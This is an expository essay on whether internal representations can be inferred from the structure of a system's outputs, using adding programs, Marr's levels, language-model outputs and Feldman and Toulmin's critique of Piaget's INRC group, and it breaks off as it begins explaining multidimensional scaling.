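# Inferring internal representations from the structure of outputs

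## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Inferring internal representations from the structure of outputs means observing a regularity in what a system produces and concluding that the same structure exists inside the system. Linguists do this when they infer a grammar in speakers' heads from the sentences those speakers accept. Psychologists do it with choices and response times, and machine learning researchers do it with the text and probabilities a language model produces. Such conclusions are sometimes correct, but different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs, as an example from elementary arithmetic shows.

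Two computer programs can add two-digit numbers in different ways. One carries digits: given 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, and prints 85. The other looks up the answer in a table of all 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, which its author worked out in advance. It prints the entry in row 47 and column 38 and does no arithmetic when it runs. Both programs print the correct sum for every pair. An observer who sees only the inputs and outputs can confirm this by testing all 8,100 pairs, but still cannot tell which program carries digits and which uses the table.

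The observer can better tell the programs apart by watching how they fail. If the carrying step fails, the carrying program's answer is ten too low whenever the units add up to ten or more, which happens in 3,645 of the 8,100 sums. For example, it gives 75 for 47 plus 38. Random damage to the table would instead spoil scattered entries. So the two programs are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for every input, only when the observer sees them working normally. Even the pattern of errors does not prove which program is running, since someone could write a table that contains exactly those 3,645 wrong answers. For machines with finitely many states, a complete record of behaviour determines the smallest machine that could produce it, called the minimal machine, but not whether the actual machine is that one or a larger one.

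In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a computer that converses using a lookup table, which stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type at each point of a one-hour conversation. The table is finite, because a typist can press only so many keys in an hour, but it is far too large to exist. The machine would converse as well as the person whose replies its programmers had imagined, yet Block thought it would have the intelligence of a jukebox. He was arguing against defining intelligence by behaviour, and for that argument the machine only has to be conceivable. The example is not evidence that any real system works from a table. A table of 8,100 sums fits easily on any computer, so it is a serious hypothesis for two-digit addition, but an observer can rule out a complete table for open-ended conversation on physical grounds, without looking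 inside the machine.

### Output structure, internal representation and formal description

Output structure is a regularity in what a system produces (sentences, choices, response times, probabilities), described without reference to the system's insides. For example, swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer of either adding program.

An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce its outputs. The carried 1 is an example, since a memory cell holds 1 if the units came to ten or more and 0 otherwise, and the step that adds the tens reads it. If no later step read the cell, it would still carry the information, but it would not be a representation in this sense. The table program has no such cell.

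Output structure need not have an internal counterpart. In the full table, the entries for 47 and 38 and for 38 and 47 hold the same number, but no step of the program connects them. A programmer could instead store only 4,095 entries and have the program put the larger number first before looking anything up. The answers would be the same, but the program would now have a step that makes order irrelevant.

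A formal description states a regularity using a logic, grammar, geometry or other mathematical system that the investigator chooses. This system, called the formalism, has properties that don't depend on what it is used to describe. For example, "carry when the units come to ten or more" describes addition in decimal notation, but in binary the carries fall in other places. Block describes two machines that multiply decimal numbers and give decimal answers. One converts its inputs to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Their input-output functions are identical, yet Block counts them as computationally different. An investigator who described both in decimal terms would get the outputs of both right but would misdescribe how the first one works.

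### Three claims about a rule

Once an investigator has a rule that describes a system's outputs, three claims are easy to run together:

- The behaviour fits the rule: every output on record is the one that the rule gives.
- The system computes the function that the rule defines: for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried, it would give the output that the rule gives.
- The system contains and uses the rule: something inside it encodes the rule or carries out its steps, and the outputs come about because of this.

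Suppose that the table has one wrong entry, at 61 plus 27, and that an observer has checked two hundred other sums. The observed behaviour fits the rule for addition, but the program does not compute addition on two-digit numbers. If the entry is corrected, the program does compute it. The claim that the program contains and uses the carrying rule is still false, and the observer cannot discover this by checking more sums.

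W. V. Quine drew a related distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by it in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it truly, but is guided by the rule only if the rule helps cause it. Quine also required that anyone guided by a rule be able to state it. This is stricter than the claim that a system contains and uses a rule, which requires only that the rule help cause the behaviour.

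"Contains" can also be read loosely or strictly. In Block's example, an adder for single binary digits sends both digits to two small devices called gates. One gate outputs 1 when the digits differ, which gives the right-hand digit of the answer. The other outputs 1 only when both digits are 1, which gives the carry, so 1 plus 1 comes out as 10, the binary numeral for two. The adder stores no instruction to carry, yet one of its parts does the carrying. It therefore contains the rule on a loose reading, but not on a strict reading that requires stored instructions the system consults.

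Much of the dispute about grammars in the head is about the strict reading. *How are grammars represented?* (Stabler 1983) examines three kinds of evidence that linguists had offered for a mentally represented grammar: explanations of language comprehension and other linguistic abilities, evidence for formal properties of the grammar's rules, and explanations of how children acquire language. Stabler argued that none of them supports the view that a grammar governs language processing the way a program governs a programmed machine. This leaves open whether the brain has parts that do what some of the rules describe, as the carry gate does.

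### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied human and machine vision, gave the standard framework for sorting such claims in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that a full understanding of a machine that processes information requires explanation at three levels:

- Computational theory: what the machine computes, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute.
- Representation and algorithm: how the machine encodes its inputs and outputs, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
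- Hardware implementation: how the encoding and the procedure exist physically.

Marr's own example was a supermarket cash register. At the level of computational theory, the register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr held that these conditions define addition. Strictly, they are too weak, since a register that went back to zero on reaching 100 would satisfy all of them. The theory needs a further condition, such as that every additional item with a positive price makes the total larger. At the level of representation and algorithm, the register might use Arabic numerals and carry from right to left. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm on entirely different hardware.

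The claim that a system computes a function belongs to the level of computational theory. The claim that it contains and uses a rule belongs to the level of representation and algorithm, where the two adding programs differ. The claim that behaviour fits a rule describes a record of outputs and belongs to none of the levels, though the record is evidence for a computational theory. None of the three claims determines the hardware.

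Marr called the levels loosely coupled, with a wide choice available at each. In *On levels*, a commentary on Stabler's article, the psychologist John Morton (1983) argued more sharply that a specification at a higher level never entails a particular one at a lower level. He added that even a complete theory of how people process language would not have to consist of components that correspond to the terms of the grammar. In a commentary printed beside Morton's, the linguist Thomas Roeper objected to Stabler's whole approach. He argued that any science with a mathematical notation and a few open definitions will admit endless logically possible realisations, and that linguists still reasonably expect a natural fit between grammar and brain. Roeper is right that a bare logical possibility is a weak reason for doubt. But the expectation of a natural fit is a hypothesis about the brain, and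 the grammar's success in describing sentences does not by itself confirm it. The alternatives are also not always far-fetched. For example, an addition program that looks up sums in a table is about as natural as one that carries digits.

It is still unsettled which level grammars belong to. Mallory reports in *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level* that linguists have for decades customarily assigned generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, to the level of computational theory, although it is unclear in what sense grammars describe computations. If the customary assignment is right, a successful grammar supports a claim about which function speakers compute, but not about the procedure they use to compute it.

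Behaviour can still provide evidence about algorithms. Marr pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. In 1976, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for stereo vision, the matching of the left eye's image to the right eye's. Evidence from human perception, mainly from behavioural experiments, convinced them that the brain does not use it. Their second algorithm, of 1979, kept the same computational theory, and the best evidence for it was also mainly behavioural. The case against the first algorithm is stronger than the case for the second, because human failures that an algorithm cannot reproduce count directly against it, while a match supports it only in comparison with the rivals that someone has thought to test.

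Time is another source of evidence. *Metalogic and the Psychology of Reasoning* (Lee, 1987) discusses a proposal by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn for comparing processes. For each input, they must give the same output and require the same amount of computation by some independent measure. Carefully interpreted reaction times might serve as that measure. The carrying program might take slightly longer to add 47 and 38 than to add 41 and 38, where nothing carries, but there is no reason to expect this difference from the table program.

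Some inferences of this kind extend to the form of a representation. Marr cites a study by Stevens (1979) in which people judged the orientation of surfaces and made errors of uniform size over a wide range of orientations. Stevens concluded that the visual system represents a surface's slant and tilt as angles and not, for example, as their cosines, because equal inaccuracies in a stored cosine would produce unequal errors in the judged angle. This inference assumes that the internal inaccuracy is the same at every orientation. If the inaccuracy of a stored cosine varied with orientation in the right way, the errors in the judged angle would also be uniform.

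### The state and its content

A representation consists of a state that carries it and its content, which is what the state is about. Lee uses Pylyshyn's example of a machine that receives the expression "(PLUS 2 3)" and prints "5". The machine's physical states and the laws that govern them explain how the shape "5" gets onto the paper. But to explain why the machine prints the name of the number five, we have to say that "2" and "3" stand for numbers, that "PLUS" stands for addition, and that two and three make five.

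The same content can be represented in many formats. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Marr, who called the numeral system a "representation" and the resulting string a "description", stressed that the choice of numeral system matters. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary numerals do the reverse. A system's answers may therefore show that it has information about a number without showing the format of that information.

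One carrier can also have different contents. Block describes a gate that outputs 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts stands for 1, the gate computes "and", which means it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 4 volts stands for 0, the same gate computes "or", and outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. An engineer who has measured every voltage still has to know how the rest of the machine uses the gate to tell whether it computes "and" or "or".

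Content is still not entirely a matter of free choice. According to Lee, Pylyshyn holds that a difference in content can affect what a device does only if it comes with a physical difference inside the device. So anyone who claims that a system distinguishes two things and acts on the distinction must accept that there are two different internal states to find.

### What an observer of a language model sees

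A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them and mixes in information from other tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. These change with the input, while the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer calculates, stay fixed after training.

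From the final activations the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit of that token as the next one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because adding one number to every logit cancels out, so even exact probabilities leave the absolute values of the logits open. The software then chooses a token, usually by a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

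A person who uses a chatbot sees only the text of the chosen tokens. Some providers also release the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and an observer without them can estimate probabilities roughly by asking the same question many times. The company that runs the model can see its activations, and so can anyone with the computing power to run it if the developer has published the weights. So a claim about "the outputs" of a language model may rest on text, probabilities or logits, which differ in how much they reveal. If a model is asked for 47 plus 38 and answers 85, an observer can't tell from the text and the probabilities whether its activations contain anything like a carried 1.

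Current research meets the same limit. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) found that when AI agents were told to dissent from a false premise, those running on one closed model reworded it in 94 per cent of the classified replies, against 24 per cent for those running on another. Arman deliberately limited the study to outputs, because a claim about internal representations would need models with open weights, probes (small models trained to read a property from activations) to look for the false premise inside them, and interventions that change the activations to see whether the agents then give up the premise.

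## Feldman and Toulmin's argument about formal descriptions of mind

In 1975 the psychologist Carol Feldman and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published "Logic and the theory of mind", a chapter in the *Nebraska Symposium on Motivation*. They argued that when psychologists describe behaviour in a formal system, the structure of the description may come from the system rather than from the minds of the people described. They were criticizing the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that logical structures underlie children's reasoning at each stage of development. Piaget expressed these structures in algebra and symbolic logic, so anyone can work out which of their properties depend on how children behave and which would hold regardless.

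### Piaget's logical structures

Piaget divided development into four stages. Infants in the sensorimotor stage deal with the world by perceiving and acting. Preoperational children can think about absent things but tend to judge by one feature, so a five-year-old will usually say that the glass where the liquid is higher holds more. Concrete-operational children, roughly those in primary school, come to understand that pouring the liquid into another glass doesn't change the amount. From about 11 or 12, in the formal-operational stage, children learn to reason systematically about possibilities as well as things in front of them.

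Ratcliff (2016), in *Heurs et malheurs d'une tentative de modélisation*, dates Piaget's attempt to formalise the structures of the mind to 1937–1972. Piaget assigned infants a group of displacements. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that meets four conditions: doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, bracketing a longer series differently doesn't change the result, one operation changes nothing, and every operation has another that undoes it. Movements across a room form a group, since a step forward and a step sideways add up to one diagonal move, and one can always go back. Piaget assigned concrete-operational children structures he devised himself and called groupings. He assigned adolescents a group of four transformations, known as the INRC group, together with a lattice, which is an ordering in which any two items have a nearest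 item above both and a nearest item below both.

Charles Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, reconstructed how Piaget probably arrived at such structures. Piaget found a class of tasks that had the same algebraic form and that children first solved in the same period. He described the form and used the description to explain why older children succeed. Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder wrote that each stage has "an overall structure in terms of which the main behavior patterns can be explained".

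One of Piaget's tasks involves a snail shell on a strip of cardboard. The snail and the cardboard can each move towards or away from a line on the table, and the child has to work out the combined result. According to Piaget and Inhelder, younger children understand that the snail and the cardboard can each go back the way they came, but fail to combine the two pairs of movements. Once children acquire the group of four transformations, they can see that moving the cardboard one way offsets the snail's movement the other way. Piaget and Inhelder thus treat the group as something that children have and use.

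How literally to read Piaget here depends partly on the translation. In one English version, Inhelder and Piaget say that reasoning is "nothing more than the propositional calculus itself". Smith (1987) preferred "nothing more than the calculus embodied in propositional operations". *Unit 3*, a teaching text on epistemology, treats this difference as decisive for understanding Piaget. On the first wording, children who reason are calculating in symbolic logic. On the second, they are performing operations (for Piaget, actions that people can carry out in thought and reverse), and logic describes how these operations fit together. The second claim is more plausible, but it still places the structure in the child and still needs evidence.

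### The INRC group

INRC stands for identity, negation, reciprocal and correlative, which are four ways of transforming a statement. The conditional "if *p* then *q*" illustrates how they work, though this example is not Feldman and Toulmin's. Let *p* be "the switch is up" and *q* be "the lamp is lit".

- Identity leaves the statement as it is: if the switch is up, the lamp is lit.
- Negation denies the whole statement: the switch is up and the lamp is not lit, or "*p* and not *q*".
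- The reciprocal denies *p* and *q* separately: if the switch is not up, the lamp is not lit. This is equivalent to "*p* or not *q*".
- The correlative does both, by denying the reciprocal: the switch is not up and the lamp is lit, or "not *p* and *q*".

The four statements are true in different cases:

| *p* | *q* | Identity: if *p* then *q* | Negation: *p* and not *q* | Reciprocal: *p* or not *q* | Correlative: not *p* and *q* |
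|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |

To check that the transformations form a group, write any statement built from *p* and *q* as *f*(*p*, *q*). Then

I gives *f*(*p*, *q*),
N gives not *f*(*p*, *q*),
R gives *f*(not *p*, not *q*),
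C gives not *f*(not *p*, not *q*).

Two denials cancel, so applying N twice brings back the original statement, and so does applying R twice. Applying N and R in either order gives C. It follows that C twice gives the original, that N and C together give R, and that R and C together give N. These results fill the whole table of combinations:

| | Identity | Negation | Reciprocal | Correlative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
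| **Identity** | identity | negation | reciprocal | correlative |
| **Negation** | negation | identity | correlative | reciprocal |
| **Reciprocal** | reciprocal | correlative | identity | negation |
| **Correlative** | correlative | reciprocal | negation | identity |

Performing any two of the four transformations in succession is equivalent to performing one of the four. I changes nothing, and each transformation undoes itself. Bracketing never matters when operations are performed in succession. The four transformations therefore form a group, known as the Klein four-group.

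The check uses only the rule that two denials cancel, not any fact about conditionals or children. It therefore works for every statement in propositional logic, including statements with three or more letters. With two letters there are sixteen possible statements, counting equivalent wordings as one, because a statement can be true or false in each of four cases. Brainerd notes that all sixteen have the INRC structure. For eight of them, the four transformations produce only two different results, though they still combine as shown in the table. For example, the reciprocal of "*p* if and only if *q*" is the same statement, and its correlative is the same as its negation.

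Suppose an experimenter names the four combinations of switch and lamp and asks a child which of them could occur. The child can accept or reject each one, so there are sixteen possible sets of answers, and each set matches exactly one of the sixteen statements. A child who tossed a coin before every answer would also produce one of these sets, and the experimenter could apply the four transformations to it with the same results. Finding the INRC group in a description written in propositional logic is therefore not a discovery about the child. The same is true of finding the lattice, because the sixteen statements form one when ordered by implication.

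Piaget's physical tasks have the group's structure for a similar reason. Brainerd's general recipe requires two variables with two values each. The transformation I leaves both variables unchanged, N changes the first, R changes the second, and C changes both. Two light switches fit this recipe just as the snail and the cardboard do.

### The argument step by step

The following premises lead to Feldman and Toulmin's conclusion, though the wording and the division into steps are a reconstruction and not theirs:

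1. Psychologists can describe children's solutions at a given stage in a formal system, such as propositional logic.
2. The description has a certain structure, such as the INRC group.
3. Every description in that system has this structure, whatever behaviour it describes.
4. A structure that every description has is no evidence about the minds of the particular children.

If all four are true, the structure of the description gives no reason to ascribe the same structure to the children. An adolescent could still have learned the four transformations and use them every day, but a psychologist would need other evidence to find this out.

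The first premise is open to doubt because Piaget's structures often describe tasks rather than what children do with them. John Flavell, who wrote a standard account of Piaget's theory in 1963, asked whether each operation in a grouping has a counterpart in children's thinking. Brainerd adds that nobody had a task for some of the structures Piaget proposed. These doubts don't help Piaget's case, since a structure that fails to describe children's behaviour can hardly explain it.

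A better objection to the argument's use of the first premise is that whether propositional logic fits children's reasoning is itself a question about children. In a commentary on Brainerd's article, Annette Karmiloff-Smith, then at Piaget's university in Geneva, discussed the claim that seven-year-olds can handle "if X then Y". She thought they were working with something like "each time X, then most likely Y". The truth of that statement doesn't depend only on whether X and Y are true in a single case, so propositional logic would misdescribe it. A psychologist who showed that twelve-year-olds use the conditional as propositional logic defines it, and that seven-year-olds do not, would have learned something about children. The INRC group would add nothing to this finding, because it follows from the logic.

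The second premise is true of the INRC group, but it leaves out a choice that the investigator has to make. Brainerd applies the group to matrix problems, in which children sort objects into rows and columns. If the matrix has more than two rows, the investigator divides the rows into two classes, does the same for the columns, and treats the classes as the two values of each variable. Four rows can go into two classes in seven ways, and so can four columns, so a four-by-four matrix yields 49 versions of the group. The algebra doesn't determine which version a child uses, if the child uses any.

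Karmiloff-Smith replied to this kind of worry by separating the stages from the mathematics. In her view, Piaget's formalisation merely reflected the state of the art in the 1950s, and he and his colleagues had since considered others. This reply protects the idea that children's thinking changes in kind. But anyone who treats the algebra as replaceable can no longer claim that children acquire that particular algebra.

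The third premise needs a separate proof for each structure. It holds for the INRC group, as the calculation shows, but not for every property that a formal description can have. Suppose a child compares three sticks and says that the first is longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. An investigator can write these judgements in logical notation even though they are not transitive. If another child's judgements are transitive over hundreds of trials, this is a fact about the child's outputs, since the same notation can express intransitive judgements. Feldman and Toulmin's argument therefore requires investigators to check, for each property, whether the behaviour could have lacked it. It does not discredit formal description in general. The same check applies to the maps that scaling methods draw from similarity judgements, and Quine's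 doubts about grammars are closely related.

Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont, a psychologist at Neuchâtel and Geneva, challenged the fourth premise in an exchange with Brainerd printed in *Continuing commentary* (1982). She asked why, if Piaget's structures merely describe tasks, the description is evident to the psychologist but not to the young child. Brainerd answered that putting a task into algebra or symbolic logic is no reason to infer that the structures are in anyone's head, and he called the inference "Platonism with a vengeance". He also complained that she had misquoted him, because he had called the structures descriptions of behaviour and not merely of tasks. Her reading was closer than he allowed, since his 1978 article says that the structures "appear to be primarily task descriptions".

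Perret-Clermont was right that the difference between ages needs an explanation. Twelve-year-olds solve problems that seven-year-olds fail, and children who answered by tossing a coin would not improve with age. The improvement shows that older children have acquired some way of solving the problems, but not that it is the structure the psychologist describes. Joseph Scandura, another commentator on Brainerd, pointed out that if one rule solves a class of tasks, infinitely many other rules also solve it.

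Scandura illustrated this with sticks arranged by length behind a screen. A child must insert a new stick in the right place and may ask the experimenter how it compares with any one of the others. Piaget held that, to avoid redundant questions, the child must understand that if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. But a child can start with the shortest stick and move along the row, stopping at the first one that is longer than the new stick. This rule always works, and the child can follow it without knowing why, just as a program can look up sums in a table without being able to add. Whoever invents the rule may need to understand transitivity, as the table's author has to know how to add.

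### Uneven performance across tasks

Piaget's defenders can accept the argument so far and look for evidence elsewhere. If one structure in the mind produces the solutions to a family of tasks, children who acquire it should begin to solve all of them at about the same age, unless something else prevents it. The algebra doesn't guarantee this result, so observing it would be evidence for the structure.

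The results mostly go against the prediction. In conservation tasks, an experimenter changes the shape or arrangement of something and asks whether the amount has changed. By Piaget's own account, children grasp conservation of quantity first, then of weight, and then of volume. Yet these tasks require identical operations, as Ellen Markman observed in her commentary on Brainerd. Piagetians call such a delay within a stage a horizontal décalage.

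Brainerd argued that the INRC group also turns up in tasks that children solve years before the stage to which Piaget assigned it. He gave three examples:

- Propositional logic. All sixteen two-letter statements have the structure, yet primary school children solve a wide variety of problems about them. The only ones they routinely fail involve invalid forms of argument.
- Conservation of number. The experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows of objects. The four transformations are to change nothing, to change what happens to the first row, to do so for the second row, and to do so for both.
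- Matrix problems, in which the rows and columns supply the two variables.

Thomas Berndt replied that the conservation example fails. On Piaget's view, adolescents differ from younger children because they can use negation and reciprocity together, and a child needs only one of them to solve a conservation task. A child can see that two rows still have the same number of objects by realising that the longer one could shrink back to its old length. Juan Pascual-Leone similarly replied that tasks children solve early must allow a simpler strategy that needs only the structures of the earlier stage.

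These replies are reasonable, but they change the theory. They explain the age at which children solve a task by how children solve it, and no longer by the task's algebraic form. If number conservation has the structure of the INRC group and children don't need the group to solve it, then finding the same structure in the snail problem doesn't show that children need the group to solve that problem.

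Markman also warned that if a study found children who could conserve without the operations that conservation supposedly requires, a Piagetian could call this another décalage. Without a rule for telling a décalage from a failed prediction, no pattern of results would count against the theory. She quoted Piaget as dismissing some correct answers as "pseudoconservation" when the child failed a second task of pouring equal amounts into a wide and a narrow glass. This made the claim that conservation requires an ability to compensate for width true by definition.

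A high correlation between tasks does not establish a common structure either, as Kurt Fischer showed. He and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between classification skill and shoe size among children aged two to seven. Any two measures that increase with age will correlate in a group of mixed ages. According to Fischer, stricter tests show that children rarely acquire different skills as close together in time as Piaget predicted.

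Some evidence does favour stages of a sort. Herman Epstein cited a study by Webb (1974) of children aged six to eleven with an IQ of 160, whose mental ages ran from about ten to about eighteen. None showed formal operations until they were close to eleven, which suggests that age sets some limit that high intelligence does not remove. Robert Siegler noted that five-year-olds rely on a single dimension in many different tasks. They say that the longer row has more objects, that the heavier side of a balance must go down, and that the longer bar must cast the longer shadow. But we can describe this regularity by saying that the children judge by one dimension, without any group or lattice, so it does not favour Piaget's algebra over the simpler description.

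Children who perform equally well can also differ in what they understand. Karmiloff-Smith described seven-year-olds who had learned to multiply weight by distance on a balance and then seemed to do as well as twelve-year-olds. Both age groups could balance the beam even when the experimenter moved the pivot off centre and let them hang weights only at the ends. When the experimenter then asked them to add two more weights, the seven-year-olds added equal weights at the two ends, as if the pivot were still in the middle, but the twelve-year-olds did not. Without this last task, an observer would have credited both ages with the same understanding. The task shows that their understanding differed, but not that the older children had the INRC group.

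So uneven performance refutes the claim that anyone who has the group can solve every task with that structure. The weaker claim that some tasks require the group could still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from studies of how children solve those tasks. Fischer kept a looser idea of a stage and cited Feldman and Toulmin in support. He wrote that, in infancy at least, development produces "systematic shifts in populations of skills". A stage is then a statistical pattern in which many skills change during the same period, and it need not come from a single underlying structure.

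### Brainerd's demand for independent measurement

Brainerd argued that a stage can explain behaviour only if the theory describes some behaviour that changes with age, proposes earlier conditions that cause the change, and provides a way to measure those conditions independently of the behaviour. Otherwise, "children do *x* because they are in stage S" only repeats that children do *x*. He compared such a statement to telling a mother that her son sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage.

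Brainerd cited George Coghill's 1929 work on salamander embryos as a case that meets the condition. Coghill distinguished five stages of movement, from the first muscular contraction to swimming, and described a state of the nervous system for each. A biologist can examine an embryo's nerves without watching it move, so the stage adds information. Nobody had a comparable way to detect the INRC group apart from the tasks it was supposed to explain. One child in Piaget's records, aged nine years and eleven months, correctly described how the snail and the cardboard moved. A psychologist may use the INRC group to describe this child's answer, but citing the group as the reason for it would be circular.

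Brainerd also suspected that many of Piaget's findings about the order of development were built into the tests. Children everywhere acquire certain abilities in the same order, and Piaget took this as a sign that the stages were real. But if a later ability consists of an earlier one plus something else, no valid test could find them in the reverse order. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence and gave the example of children learning to add before they learn to multiply. Feldman and Toulmin's objection is similar, but it concerns the formalism instead of the tests.

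However, the example weakened Brainerd's own argument. Berndt observed that children who memorised multiplication tables might multiply before they could add, and Scandura that a child can find three times two by counting the cells of a grid. Whether multiplication contains addition therefore depends on how the child multiplies. Brainerd had assumed something about the process from a mathematical definition, the kind of step he criticised in Piaget. He was right that the order is trivial when a test includes an earlier test, but one has to know the process to tell when it does.

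The demand for independent measurement drew several objections. Robert Ennis thought it too strict, because physicists and biologists used atoms and genes to explain things before they could measure them independently. He also defended modest explanations, such as telling an employee that his boss snapped at him because she is in a grumpy mood. The employee learns that his own blunder was not the reason, even if the only evidence for the mood is that she has snapped at others. Flavell and Katherine Nelson each accused Brainerd of confusing the question of what thinking produces a child's answer with the question of how the child came to think that way. One can answer the first without answering the second, so it is wrong to reject an explanation of the child's answer because it doesn't explain how the thinking developed.

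These objections weaken Brainerd's condition but don't remove the need for further evidence. Atoms explained many kinds of observation besides those used to introduce them, and the boss's mood predicts how she will treat the next person. Ina Uzgiris suggested that Piagetians could get similar evidence by determining a child's stage from one set of tasks and using it to predict performance on others. This avoids the circularity without measuring the brain, but Piaget's theory mostly failed the test because children performed unevenly across tasks. Siegler pointed out that Brainerd himself had found ways to measure compensation, identity and reversibility separately, three of the notions Piaget used to explain conservation. So Brainerd's condition could be met, and the INRC group's failure to meet it can't be blamed on an unreasonable standard.

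### Olson's structuralist reply

David Olson, a psychologist in Toronto, rejected the idea of explanation behind Brainerd's demand. He regarded the search for separately measurable causes as a remnant of behaviourism, which the most productive human sciences had given up. He thought that explaining an event means describing it "in terms of the structure of the mechanism or system that produces it". The sounds "r" and "l" distinguish words in English but not, he wrote, in Chinese. Linguists explain this by the sounds' place in each language's system, without looking for a separate stimulus that causes each sound. He argued that psychologists should likewise explain a child's action by the organised set of mental relations it belongs to.

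Olson supported this with three observations. Children he asked to make an X out of draughts pieces would not let the middle piece belong to both diagonals. Another researcher found that children building a staircase that went up and then down insisted on two top blocks, one for each side. A third researcher found that young children playing "Baa Baa Black Sheep" on bells wanted a separate bell for each of the first two notes, although the notes are the same. Olson traced all three to cognitive structures that lack reversibility, and remarked that few other theories would even give a reason to compare them.

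This is a better case for Piaget than the algebra of the snail problem, because the children could have behaved otherwise and the theory connects tasks that look unrelated. But a child may believe that each line, staircase or note should have its own pieces, which would explain all three results without any general lack of reversibility. To decide between the two explanations, an experimenter could ask the same children whether "not more" means "less". Olson also attributed this judgement to reversibility, and a belief about pieces would not affect it.

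Olson's definition does not answer Feldman and Toulmin, though, because it assumes the point at issue. Under the definition, the structure of the mechanism that produces an event can explain the event, which few would deny. The dispute is over whether the structure Piaget wrote down is the structure of that mechanism. Olson conceded that Piaget may not have characterised it adequately and claimed only that he had posed the right problem. That claim is defensible, but it does not support the INRC group.

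### The charge at the Piaget–Chomsky debate

Feldman and Toulmin's chapter appeared in the year Piaget met Noam Chomsky at Royaumont, near Paris, to debate how much of language and thought is innate. Chomsky's side faced a similar objection there, that it is a fallacy to ascribe to the brain "what is only an abstract property of its operations". An editorial text on the debate, quoted in Daily Papert's *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, associates this objection with Seymour Papert, Toulmin himself and the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

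Putnam's example was the White Mountains. If he knows their geography, his brain represents it in some way, but that geography is not a description of his brain. Jacques Mehler made the same point about genes, noting that if eye colour is innate, it doesn't follow that the genes have a colour.

Both examples are correct, but neither refutes the claim that a grammar is innate or that the brain represents it. In Putnam's example the brain does represent the geography, and in Mehler's eye colour is innate. The examples show that we can't infer what a state is like from what it represents or causes. A defender of Chomsky can agree and reply that he claimed only that something in the brain fixes which sentences a speaker accepts, not that neurons have the shape of a grammar. The examples do count against someone who reads the parts of a grammar as a list of the parts of the brain.

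Feldman and Toulmin's objection to Piaget goes further, because it does not grant that the mind represents the structure at all. Someone who can lead a party across the White Mountains, take detours and say which valley comes next has given good evidence that they know the area's geography, since without that knowledge they would get lost. Answers that fit a formula of propositional logic are not comparable evidence that the mind represents the INRC group, because random answers also fit some formula.

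The objection also affects an argument that Jerry Fodor, who took Chomsky's side, had published in the same year. According to Epstein's commentary on Brainerd, Fodor held that if there are stages, a system can pass from one to the next only if something outside it expands it. On this view, a child whose reasoning is confined to a weaker logic cannot formulate a stronger one, and so could not learn it. This is a serious difficulty for Piaget if children at each stage really reason in the logic he assigned to them. If that logic belongs only to the psychologist's description, so does the change from a weaker system to a stronger one. The child may instead be learning, for example, to take the position of the pivot into account before adding weights to a balance.

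## Maps of concepts drawn from associations and similarity judgements

Psychologists often use similarity ratings, word associations or odd-one-out choices to map what people know about a set of concepts, placing similar concepts close together. A flat map has certain geometrical properties whatever the data are. Feldman and Toulmin's argument therefore applies here too, and we need to check whether the judgements could have lacked the property that the map displays.

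### From judgements to numbers

Ratings give similarities directly. If a participant rates the similarity of a turtle and a tortoise as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, the investigator can subtract the rating from 7 to get a dissimilarity of 1.

Word associations must first be converted into a measure of similarity. Suppose that "dog" makes six people think of "pet" and four think of "bark", while "cat" makes six think of "pet" and four think of "claw". The cosine commonly measures how alike two such sets of responses are. The investigator treats each set of counts as a vector, multiplies the two counts for each response, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Here the cosine is 36/52, or about 0.69. It would be 1 if the responses came in the same proportions and 0 if the two cues had no response in common.

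In an odd-one-out task, participants see three items and pick the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analysing such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A participant who picks the car in effect judges the suit and the flamingo to be the most similar pair. The proportion of trials in which participants keep two items together serves as a measure of the items' similarity.

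Whether people pair two items depends on the third. As *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. A single map can fit this example by placing milk close to the tomato and even closer to wine.

### Multidimensional scaling step by step

Multidimensional scaling is a family of methods for finding points whose distances match a table of dissimilarities. The version known as classical scaling has four steps:

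1. Square every dissimilarity.
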